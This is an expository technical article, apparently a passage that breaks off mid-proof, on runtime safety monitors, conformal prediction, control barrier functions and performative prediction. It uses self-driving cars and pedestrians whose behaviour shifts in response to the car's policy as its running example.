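# Runtime safety monitoring when the agent reshapes its own environment

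## Runtime monitors, safety margins and the assumption of a fixed world

Runtime safety monitoring means watching a system while it operates and warning or stepping in before it does harm. A runtime monitor estimates whether the system is breaking a safety requirement or soon will. Engineers fit monitors to cars, drones and aircraft whose software is too complicated to prove safe in advance. Most of these monitors rely on data from earlier operation, and therefore on the assumption that the world will keep behaving as it did then. That assumption can fail when the monitored system itself changes its environment.

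A self-driving car approaching a crossing predicts the path of a pedestrian who may step out. Because predictions can be wrong, the car keeps some extra distance from the predicted path. Its engineers chose this distance, the safety margin, from recordings of past crossings. But the margin changes how the car drives, and pedestrians react to its driving. A car with a wide margin slows early, and a pedestrian may stroll across in front of it. The same pedestrian may hurry, stop or step back if a narrow margin lets the car approach the crossing fast. The recordings therefore show how people reacted to the car's old way of driving, which the new margin has changed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

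In control theory, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the car chooses its action (steering, braking) in each state, and it includes any safety device that can override the choice. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the present state and the action. In the model that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, the pedestrian's next position depends on the pedestrian's current position, the car's state, the car's action and a random term that represents the pedestrian's intentions. Earlier methods for planning with safety guarantees left out the car's state and action, so in those methods the pedestrian walks the same way whatever the car does.

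### Reporting, predicting and overriding

*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) describes traditional monitors as checking, at each moment, whether the states recorded so far break the system's specification. Such a monitor might log that the car came within a metre of a pedestrian at 14:02. That record could help an investigator, but it comes too late to protect the pedestrian. A predictive monitor instead estimates whether a violation will occur within some look-ahead period, while there is still time to brake.

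Either kind only outputs a verdict. A safety filter also replaces an unsafe action with a safe one close to it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, survey the wider family of such devices, which they call enforcers. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the usual enforcer is a "shield". Some shields replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, while others remove unsafe actions from its options beforehand.

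The hard part is intervening early enough. Many enforcers outside AI step in only when the observed record is about to violate the specification, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that for a learning agent this may be too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h two metres from a pedestrian has no safe action left. The enforcer therefore has to look ahead, which requires a model of how the environment will respond. The standard way to build a shield uses the safety rule and a model that captures "all safety-relevant dynamics of the environment". If pedestrians start to cross the road differently, that model will be out of date.

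The difference between a monitor and a filter also affects the data. A monitor that only writes to a log doesn't change how the car drives, but a filter is part of the policy, so any adjustment to it does. A monitor that warns a human driver falls in between, because the driver may or may not brake.

### From a model to an alarm

The simplest predictive monitor for a car computes time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives two seconds, so a monitor with a three-second look-ahead sounds the alarm. Its only model of the world is that everything keeps its present velocity.

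Richer monitors output a probability. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) do most of the computation before the system runs. They simulate the system and record how far the perceived state differs from the true one, which gives a table of error probabilities (say, one chance in seven that the perceived speed is 2 to 3 m/s too high). They also divide the range of possible states into small boxes and work out which boxes can follow which under each action. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities over all paths through such a model, then finds the lowest probability of staying out of unsafe states for a fixed number of steps, for every box and action. The results are stored in a table. At runtime, the monitor looks up the entry for the current state estimate and chosen action. The probability of harm is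 one minus that entry, and an operator can set an alarm to sound when it passes a threshold.

Cleaveland and colleagues call such probabilities calibrated if, for example, 95% of the occasions on which the monitor outputs "95% safe" turn out safe, and conservative if at least 95% do. They prove that their monitor is conservative if the underlying model is conservative and the state estimates are calibrated. That model includes the controller, so the table holds for the controller used to build it.

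Any alarm can err in two directions. It can stay silent before a real violation (a missed danger) or sound when none was coming (a false alarm). Henzinger and colleagues measured both on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, where danger meant coming within half a metre of the track's edge. They tried two families of controllers: one steers towards the widest open gap, the other tracks a planned path. These are the rates for plain time-to-collision, with misses as a share of the dangerous cases and false alarms as a share of the safe ones:

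| Controller | Look-ahead | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-following | 0.5 s | 19.2% | 1.8% |
| Gap-following | 1.0 s | 8.9% | 19.8% |
| Path-tracking | 0.5 s | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Path-tracking | 1.0 s | 13.0% | 23.6% |

The longer look-ahead produces many more false alarms with both families of controller, but reduces misses only with gap-following. The comparison between controllers is more relevant here because it shows that error rates depend on the policy as well as the monitor. With the same monitor, car and half-second look-ahead, the miss rate differs by a factor of four between controllers. A better monitor narrows this difference without removing it. The one Henzinger and colleagues propose, which also extrapolates the curve of the recent path, missed under 1% of dangers at half a second with either family, but its false alarm rate was 5.4% with gap-following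 and 1.4% with path-tracking.

### Split conformal prediction

To set the car's margin, we can use split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a list of past prediction errors into a margin with a stated failure rate. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), applied to the pedestrian example.

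1. Fit the path predictor on one set of crossings, then leave it alone.
2. Take 99 further crossings that played no part in the fitting. For each one, write down the largest distance, at any moment of the crossing, between where the predictor put the pedestrian and where the pedestrian really was. This is the crossing's score.
3. Choose the tolerated failure rate α, here 10%. With n recorded scores, compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up. For n = 99 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
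4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. This is the score quantile q, and it becomes the margin r.

Suppose the 90th error is 1.2 metres. The software draws a tube of that radius around the predicted path. If the car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the person, it must stay at least 2.0 metres from every predicted position. The guarantee is that the next pedestrian stays inside the tube for the whole crossing with probability at least 90% (and at most 91%, if no two errors are equal). This probability is called the coverage.

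The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a poor one makes large errors and so produces a wide tube. It also holds for any sample size, but a tiny sample gives useless results. With eight recordings, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the margin to infinity by convention.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the 90% probability is an average over the recorded crossings as well as the new one. An unlucky batch of 99 recordings can therefore give the car a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new crossings. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting the margin at a higher-ranked error. In their car-and-pedestrian simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect 1,000 crossings at a time and want 95% confidence that the batch will give a margin covering at least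 90% of new crossings. Their formula selects the 939th smallest error, while the ordinary rule would select the 901st.

The same ranking trick can set an alarm threshold. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches half a g. It predicts the aircraft's state that far ahead and scores the prediction by whether it is closer to known unsafe examples or to known safe ones, with lower scores meaning danger. With 50 simulated unsafe flights and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of those flights' scores, and the alarm sounds at or below it. In tests the miss rate stayed under the chosen limit, but the method does not limit false alarms, which the researchers had to measure separately.

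### Where the guarantee needs a fixed world

All of this depends on one assumption, exchangeability. A set of observations is exchangeable if they were equally likely to turn up in any order, like cards from a well-shuffled deck. Independent draws from a single unchanging source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent, as with cards dealt without replacement.

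To prove the result for the 99 crossings, we add the new crossing's error to the list, making 100 errors. If the 100 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. Ties need a little care but don't weaken this bound. Whenever the new error is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 of the original 99 errors lie below it, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of them, which is the margin, and the pedestrian stays in the tube.

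The proof uses exchangeability at only one step, to show that the new error is equally likely to take any rank, but the rest of the argument depends on that step. If pedestrians behave more erratically around the new driving style than the old one, the new error ranks near the top of the list more often than it should, and the proof doesn't limit how much more often. Coverage could be 88% or zero. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give this same example, noting that crossings in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a crossing in front of a car that accelerates.

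Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data behind a model and the data it receives in use. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and the couplings between road users among the causes of distribution shift in traffic. A car has no effect on fog, but it can affect the couplings between itself and other road users.

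### Control barrier functions

A margin only works if some part of the policy enforces it. A widely used way to do this is with a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive when the state is in the safe set and negative when it is outside. For the car, h can be the gap to the pedestrian minus the required 0.8 metres.

The policy must then obey a speed limit on h:

dh/dt ≥ −c·h

where c is a positive constant, the decay rate. With c at 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at 5 m/s when h is 10 metres and at 1 m/s when h is 2 metres. At h = 0 it may not close the gap at all. To see that this keeps the car safe, look at the product e^(ct)·h. Its rate of change is e^(ct)·(dh/dt + c·h), which the condition makes zero or positive, so the product never falls. Hence h at time t is at least e^(−ct) times its starting value. If h starts positive it can shrink towards zero for ever without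 crossing it.

That argument uses the true dynamics, and engineers only have a model f̂ of them. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore work with a stricter condition:

∇h·f̂(x, u) + c·h(x) ≥ ‖∇h‖·r

Here x is the state, u the action and ∇h the gradient of h, which measures how steeply h changes as the state changes. The first term is the rate of change of h according to the model. The right-hand side is the most that a model error of size r could take away from that rate, so if the true error never exceeds r, the original speed limit holds in the real world. Unlike the tube's margin, which was a distance, r is an error in a rate of change. If r is 0.5 m/s and h shrinks metre for metre with the gap, the permitted closing speed, according to the model, drops from 5 to 4.5 m/s at h = 10 metres and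 from 1 to 0.5 m/s at 2 metres. It reaches zero at 1 metre, which leaves the last metre as a reserve for model error.

The safety filter enforces the condition by replacing the action that the driving software proposes at each instant with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed action already satisfies it, the filter leaves it unchanged. For the usual kind of model, finding the closest action is a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective, which a computer can solve while the car is moving.

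The safety proof requires the model error to stay below r only along the path the system actually follows. A bound over all states and actions would also work, but nobody knows the worst error, and a safe guess would be enormous. Because the proof needs only the error along the path, r can be chosen by conformal prediction, which involves running the system 99 times, recording the largest model error on each run, and taking the 90th smallest as r. However, this r reflects only the states those runs visited, which depend on the policy, and putting the new r into the filter changes the policy.

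### The loop

So the margin sets the policy, through the filter or the planner, and the policy determines how close the car comes to pedestrians and how fast. The pedestrians, who are the car's environment, respond to that, and the cameras record their responses. The prediction errors calculated from these recordings are then used to set the next margin. Machine-learning theorists study such loops as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it predicts.

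The simulated pedestrian of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shows how strong the link can be. It walks at a steady 0.5 units per second, with a little noise, and the nearby car adds a push directly away from itself. The push is 0.1 units per second at a distance of three units and 0.5, equal to the pedestrian's walking speed, at one unit. The researchers deliberately left the push out of the predictor, so any displacement it causes shows up as prediction error.

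If this car starts with a wide margin, it keeps its distance and the pedestrians walk almost as predicted. The errors are small, so recalibration narrows the margin. The car then passes closer and affects the pedestrians' movement more, which makes the next errors larger than the ones that justified the narrower margin. Recalibrating on those larger errors widens the margin again.

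## Three ways an agent can change the data its monitor relies on

The pedestrian in that simulation always moves away from the car by the same rule, but a real pedestrian may follow a different rule after meeting many such cars. A car can also change its own data without affecting anybody, by driving somewhere new. Old recordings remain more useful in some of these cases than in others, so it helps to separate them.

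The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of reaching state s′ from state s after action a. A new policy can change how often the pair (s, a) occurs and which states tend to follow it.

### New situations under the same dynamics

Suppose a delivery company changes its cars' policy so that they take shortcuts past schools. Adults and children cross the road as before, so P stays the same, but the cars now meet more children. Suppose also that the path predictor's error is always below 1.2 metres for adults and above 1.2 metres for children. If children go from 2% to 30% of the pedestrians the cars meet, a 1.2-metre margin goes from covering 98% of crossings to covering 70%.

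Theorists describe this mix of situations with the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted version:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the discount factor γ < 1 gives later steps less weight. Changing the policy changes d even when P stays fixed.

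Statisticians call it covariate shift when inputs change in frequency but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define a version with a loop in it, feedback covariate shift. Their main example is a protein engineer who measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a new protein. The data arise in three steps:

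1. The training inputs X come from some fixed distribution, and nature supplies each label Y according to P(Y | X).
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, through the fitted model and whatever algorithm uses it.
3. The next input comes from this new distribution, and nature supplies its label by the same P(Y | X) as before.

The protein engineer's new inputs depend on her training data, unlike those in ordinary covariate shift. If she had measured different proteins, she would have proposed a different new one. A safety margin fitted to recordings creates the same dependence, because different recordings would have produced a different margin, and the vehicle would have driven differently.

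Fannjiang and colleagues restore the coverage guarantee by weighting each old record by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record's input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Because the new distribution depends on the data, they recompute that distribution for each record, treating the record as the new case and the new case as part of the training data. The method doesn't require the new inputs to depend smoothly on the data, but it does require P(Y | X) to stay fixed.

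One of the paper's examples is self-driving software that relies on computer vision. The example is reasonable if the label is "there is a pedestrian in this image", since a change in driving policy doesn't change what a given image shows. It is weaker if the label is where the pedestrian will be in two seconds, because the driving policy can affect that.

### Agents that react by a fixed rule

A pedestrian who steps back as a car comes close is reacting to what the car is doing at that moment. Let σ(b | s, a) be the probability that the pedestrian makes move b when the car takes action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the physics of what happens next. Adding up over the pedestrian's possible moves gives

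P(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

If σ and T stay fixed, so does P. A new policy then changes the pedestrian's behaviour only by changing the car's position or action, so a predictor that takes both as inputs can remain correct. Leaving out an input, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues did with the car's push, can make fixed dynamics appear to change.

Other agents respond to the policy as a whole. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a standard model of loan applicants who know how a bank scores them. Each applicant alters their details to maximise the benefit of a better decision minus the cost of the alterations. An applicant may raise their income a little with a second job, but cannot change their date of birth. The applicants' rule never changes, but the bank's scoring model is one of its inputs,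 so a new scoring model brings in different applications.

Game theorists call the bank the leader and the applicants followers. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how followers change their policies when the leader changes its own, which alters the dynamics the leader faces. In the formula above, σ becomes σ_π because the followers' moves now depend on the policy π as well as on the current state and action. The sum therefore also depends on π.

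### Dynamics that change with the policy

We write P_π for dynamics that depend on the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced this setting to reinforcement learning. We can test for this dependence by holding the state and action fixed and changing only the policy. For example, suppose a pedestrian is two metres from the kerb and a car 20 metres away is braking gently. If the pedestrian is more likely to step out in a city where cars always stop than in one where they often don't, the dynamics depend on the policy.

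The pedestrian doesn't need to know the car's software for this to happen. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the usual theory lets people respond to a model's exact parameters, which is rarely realistic, and that some later work assumes people respond the same way to models that behave identically. The later assumption is the natural one for traffic.

Experiments provide some evidence that people's responses to automated cars change in this way. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) tested cars that use a game-theoretic model of the human driver to choose manoeuvres that will make that driver slow down or yield. Online participants met the car repeatedly in three driving scenarios, and they passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001). People driving in person also got further along the lane by the end, so the car was slowing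 them less. The roundabout was an exception because people rarely yielded there at any stage. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a later account of the work, describes drivers learning to ignore the car's manoeuvres or to anticipate and avoid them. These results come from drivers and compare early with late encounters, not one policy with another, but they show that a response measured in the first encounter can be a poor guide to responses in later ones.

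### Memory

Such learning takes time, so the response may depend on earlier policies as well as the current one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model this with a transition map, which takes the population's current distribution and the newly deployed model and returns the next distribution. In one of their examples, a share δ of the old distribution gives way in each round to the distribution that the new model would eventually produce:

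new distribution = (1 − δ) · old distribution + δ · D(θ)

Here θ is the deployed model and D(θ) is the distribution that eventually results from deploying it. If δ is 0.2 and a round is a week, 20% of the adjustment has happened after one week, 67% after five and 89% after ten. An engineer who recalibrates a margin on the first week's recordings is mostly measuring reactions to the previous policy. In another of the paper's examples, groups learn of each change at different speeds, so one group may be up to date while another still responds to a model that the institution withdrew several rounds ago.

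The waiting time varies. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic settles within hours of a change in navigation advice, while a bank may wait years for applicants to finish adapting. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to policies. In its model, the new dynamics depend on the deployed policy and the previous dynamics, and they settle at P_π if the operator keeps policy π in place. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployments.

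Memory also matters when an operator deploys a mixture, drawing one of several policies at random for each trip. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the mixture. This assumption fits a pedestrian who reacts only to the car in front of them, but not one whose habits come from hundreds of earlier cars, because those habits reflect the whole mixture.

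### Three hard examples

A pedestrian who crosses the same street every day learns over several months that these cars always stop. On any one day, the pedestrian reacts to each car by a fixed rule, and a model with the car's speed and distance as inputs will predict the reaction well. Over the months the rule changes, so the pedestrian responds differently to the same car at the same distance and speed, which makes this a case of P_π with memory. The habit would probably fade if the cars stopped yielding, though perhaps only after some near misses.

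A heavy automated truck wears ruts into a gravel road by following almost exactly the same line on every trip. Nobody is reacting to the truck, and the laws of physics stay the same, but the same steering command at the same position now produces a different movement. If the truck measures rut depth, that depth is part of the state and the dynamics are fixed, so the truck has only reached new states. If it doesn't, the dynamics its monitor observes depend on past driving. Unlike habits, old ruts remain when a new policy moves the truck to a different line. This conflicts with Rank and colleagues' assumption that the dynamics under a constant policy end up the same wherever they started.

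A software agent might raise a time limit in a configuration file from 30 seconds to 300, so that a command that used to time out can keep running. If the monitor reads that file, the edit is an ordinary action that changes the state. If it records only commands and their results, its logs will show the same command behaving differently, with no cause recorded. The change is instant, and an operator can inspect it exactly and undo it, so it is much easier to handle than a habit. In practice, it is hard to know which of many thousands of files the monitor should read.

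### The enlarged-state objection

In the last two examples, the changing dynamics became fixed once we measured one more quantity. This suggests the general objection that dynamics appear to depend on the policy only because the state description is too small. If we add the pedestrian's habits, the depth of the ruts and the contents of the file to the state, P is fixed again and the agent is just visiting new states.

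This is mathematically correct, and it always works. In the extreme, we can put the whole history of deployed policies into the state, which then includes whatever the response depends on. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly treat performative prediction with memory as a decision process in which the state is the current distribution of the population and the action is deploying a model. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021), people carry their own state, such as a credit history that takes months to build, and it changes with fixed probabilities for any given deployed model. The objection is also useful in practice, because it gives engineers a reason to look for the missing quantity before they conclude that the world has changed. If that quantity is rut depth, a sensor to measure it could be cheap.

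A monitor depends on what engineers can measure and model. The transition map of Brown and colleagues is fixed, but the institution deploying the model doesn't know it in advance, and a camera can't record what a pedestrian expects. *When Environments Shift* assumes that a hidden factor governs how other road users move, and replaces it with an observable quantity. In the simulation, this quantity is the average sideways speed of two other road users over a short initial period. The researchers train a generative model to produce prediction errors for any value of that quantity, set the margin from these synthetic errors, and add an allowance for the mismatch between the model and reality. With this allowance, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten simulated environments, including five kept out of the training. However, the researchers need some data from the new conditions or similar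 ones to size the allowance, and they leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

Sample size is also a problem. A thousand crossings in one week provide a thousand observations of how a pedestrian responds to a nearby car, but only about one of how a city's habits develop under a policy, because all the pedestrians live in the same city at the same point in its history. Engineers would need data from many cities or many years to learn the dynamics of the enlarged state.

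Reweighting doesn't solve this problem, because it can only change how much existing records count. If no earlier policy stopped at every crossing, the old data contain no pedestrians who have learned to expect a stop. Enlarging the state does replace P_π with fixed dynamics, but there are often no data for the states that matter.

### Conformal policy control

When the dynamics are fixed in terms of things we can measure, old data can support strong conclusions about a new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe enough and a new one that performs better but may not be safe. It uses records from the safe policy to decide how far to move towards the new one.

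For example, a car at a crossing can brake early or keep its pace. The safe policy brakes early 90% of the time. The car comes too close to the pedestrian in 1% of the crossings where it brakes early and in 20% of those where it keeps its pace, so the safe policy's overall risk is 2.9%. The new policy would choose each option half the time.

To estimate the new policy's risk without deploying it, we weight each old record by the likelihood ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the safe policy's. Records of keeping pace get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and records of braking early get 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, which is about 10.5%. We can calculate the weights exactly because we have both policies.

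If 10.5% is too risky, the method caps the ratio. With a cap of k, the deployed policy is

π_k(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), k · π_safe(a | x))

where x is the situation and ∝ means that we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. No action can then have a weight above k before rescaling. A very low cap gives back the safe policy, and a high one gives the new policy:

| Cap k | Share of crossings where the car keeps its pace | Risk |
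|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 38% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 10.5% |

With real data these risks are estimates, and choosing the boldest policy that appears safe favours policies whose estimates happen to be too low. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safest cap and raise it step by step, recomputing the weighted risk each time. They stop at the first cap whose risk exceeds the tolerance and use the one before it. This ensures that every smaller cap has also passed, which matters because risk may not rise steadily with the cap. They also include the next, unseen case in each calculation, assuming the worst possible loss and the largest weight it could have. If the tolerance in our example is 7%, and we ignore the extra term for the unseen case, the search through the table stops at 3 and the car uses a cap of 2.

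The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than "risk at most 7%", because the bound adds a term that grows with how much swapping one record for another would change the chosen cap. If a swap changes the cap by 2% on average, the bound is 7% + 0.93 × 2%, or about 8.9%. The bound also assumes that the weights are computed exactly. That takes too much computation in practice, so the researchers approximate the weights by treating all past policies as one mixture.

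The last step is to draw actions from the capped policy, which rejection sampling does without retraining. The software draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability k · π_safe/π_new, or always if that number is above one. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With k = 2, it accepts every proposal to brake early and 40% of the proposals to keep pace. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 50 to brake early and 20 to keep pace, so 29% of the accepted actions are to keep pace, as in the table. When the cap is low, it is more efficient to propose actions from the safe policy, with a matching acceptance rule.

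One of Prinster and colleagues' three main experiments tests the underlying method of risk control without a policy cap. They took medical answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written and another model had split into separate claims, then removed claims below a confidence threshold to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods.

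The researchers applied the policy cap to a learning program that chose which records to study next. The datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, with between 1,503 and 33,005 records each. The program began with 48 records and picked ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was least certain about. The researchers had marked unusual records as likely to break a constraint, so this preference led the program towards violations. With the cap, the violation rate stayed at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases ending lower than without the cap.

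The hardest test used a small language model trained to write 32-symbol sequences that score well on an artificial problem resembling protein design, where some sequences are infeasible. Over 20 rounds of further training, the infeasible share rose quickly to over 80% without the cap but stayed near the chosen level with it. Fairly loose caps, above 60%, even produced slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

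These are good results for fixed dynamics, but in all three experiments the thing being judged could not respond. A medical claim doesn't become false because a program selects it, and the test problem set which sequences were feasible.

### What breaks when the dynamics change

Prinster and colleagues state that their method assumes a stationary environment. To see where the assumption enters, write out the probability of one complete record, with situation x, action a and outcome y:

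p(x) · π(a | x) · P(y | x, a)

The correct weight for an old record is this product under the new policy divided by the same product under the old one. If p and P are the same under both policies, they cancel and leave the ratio of the two policies, which engineers can calculate. If the dynamics depend on the policy, two more ratios remain: how much more often situation x now arises, and how much more likely outcome y now is after the same action. These depend on how people react to the new policy, so nobody can calculate them from records made before people encountered it.

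With the cap of 2, the estimated risk is 6.4%. Suppose pedestrians notice that fewer cars brake for them and start to dash across, so that keeping pace leads to a violation in 30% of cases instead of 20%. The true risk is then 0.71 × 1% + 0.29 × 30%, or about 9.3%, which is above the 7% tolerance. Collecting more data under the safe policy would only make the engineers more confident in the 6.4% estimate. Pedestrians might equally become more careful, which would make the estimate too high, but we can't tell from the old records which will happen.

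Small changes also compound over a sequence of moves, because the missing ratio for a whole crossing is a product with one factor for each time step. If the new dynamics make each step of a dangerous path 1% more likely, a 50-step path becomes about 1.6 times as likely (1.01^50).

The cap limits how much the car's behaviour changes. To turn that into a limit on risk, we would also need to know how strongly people respond to a given change in behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a bound on this response and widen the safety margin in proportion to the change in policy. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for shifts in the situations that arise and recalibrating when they occur. But recalibrating the cap changes the policy again, and pedestrians will adapt to that change too.

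## Performative stability and performative optimality

If pedestrians adapt to every recalibration, engineers need to decide what sort of policy they want to end up with. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proposed the two answers that most later research builds on. Its first example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

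Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast would still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Unlike a single forecast, a machine-learning model predicts for many people with a limited set of parameters and will usually be wrong about some of them. The model that still fits the data after deployment may therefore not be the one with the smallest errors.

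### Scoring a model on its own data and on another model's

The distribution map D(·) assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once θ is deployed. The basic theory leaves out memory. Let z be one record from that distribution and ℓ(z; θ) the loss of model θ on it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

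The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles in the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ produces the data and θ′ is the model we score on them. Engineers who replay last month's driving logs to test a new policy are estimating the decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ′), where θ is the old policy and θ′ is the new one. The performative risk of the new policy is DPR(θ′, θ′), and estimating it requires logs collected under the new policy, which don't exist yet.

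A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it produces:

θ_PS minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ) over θ

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO minimises DPR(θ, θ) over θ

We define performative stability by comparing models in a fixed environment, and performative optimality by comparing them when each is evaluated in the environment it produces.

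Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, so predicting a higher probability of heads makes heads more likely. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Its predictions are too extreme, but they also make the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the average error more than the exaggeration increases it. A runtime monitor trained to be performatively optimal could output miscalibrated probabilities for the same reason.

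### A car choosing its speed

The next example is constructed, and its units are arbitrary. A car chooses a speed v between 0 and 1 for a street with many pedestrians. Its cost is

½v² − zv

where z is how far pedestrians give way. The first term stands for energy and wear, and the second for the progress that a clear road allows. Pedestrians give way further to faster cars, so z averages 0.3 + 0.25v.

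To find the stable speed, hold the pedestrians fixed. If z averages some number, the cheapest speed is that same number, because the slope of the cost is v − z. The speed is therefore stable when v = 0.3 + 0.25v, which gives v = 0.4 and a cost of −0.08. To find the optimal speed, put the pedestrians' response into the cost before minimising:

PR(v) = ½v² − (0.3 + 0.25v)v = 0.25v² − 0.3v

This is lowest at v = 0.6, where the cost is −0.09. The decoupled risks show where the difference comes from:

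| Pedestrians' behaviour | Cost of driving at 0.4 | Cost of driving at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to cars at 0.4 (average z = 0.40) | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Adapted to cars at 0.6 (average z = 0.45) | −0.10 | −0.09 |

In both rows, the slower speed has the lower risk. So 0.6 is not the best speed for the environment it produces, and an engineer who refitted the speed on data collected at 0.6 would get 0.45. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative optima in general need not have the lowest risk on their own distribution.

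Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into two parts, learning and steering. Learning is the improvement measured in current conditions, and steering is the improvement that comes from moving the data to a different distribution. When the car's speed goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the cost in current conditions rises from −0.08 to −0.06, so learning contributes a loss of 0.02. Pedestrians then step back further, which lowers the cost to −0.09, so steering contributes a gain of 0.03. Overall, the higher speed lowers the car's cost by 0.01, and only because it makes people give way.

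### Sensitivity and the distance between the two points

The maximum distance between the stable and optimal points depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this response with the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, also called the earth mover's distance. If we picture two distributions as heaps of earth, W₁ is the smallest average distance we must move the earth to turn one heap into the other. If a new policy makes every pedestrian give way 5 cm further, the distance between the old and new distributions is 5 cm. It is also 5 cm if one pedestrian in ten gives way 50 cm further and the others don't change.

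The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

When ε = 0, the data do not depend on the model, so the stable and optimal points coincide. In the speed example, ε is 0.25 if every pedestrian shifts by the same amount as the average.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point and every optimal point satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2 · L_z · ε / m

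under three conditions. The map must be ε-sensitive. The loss must change by at most L_z when a record z moves by one unit. The loss must also be strongly convex in θ with constant m, which means that on any fixed distribution it rises by at least ½m·d² at a distance d from its minimum.

The proof is short. Let d be the distance between the two points.

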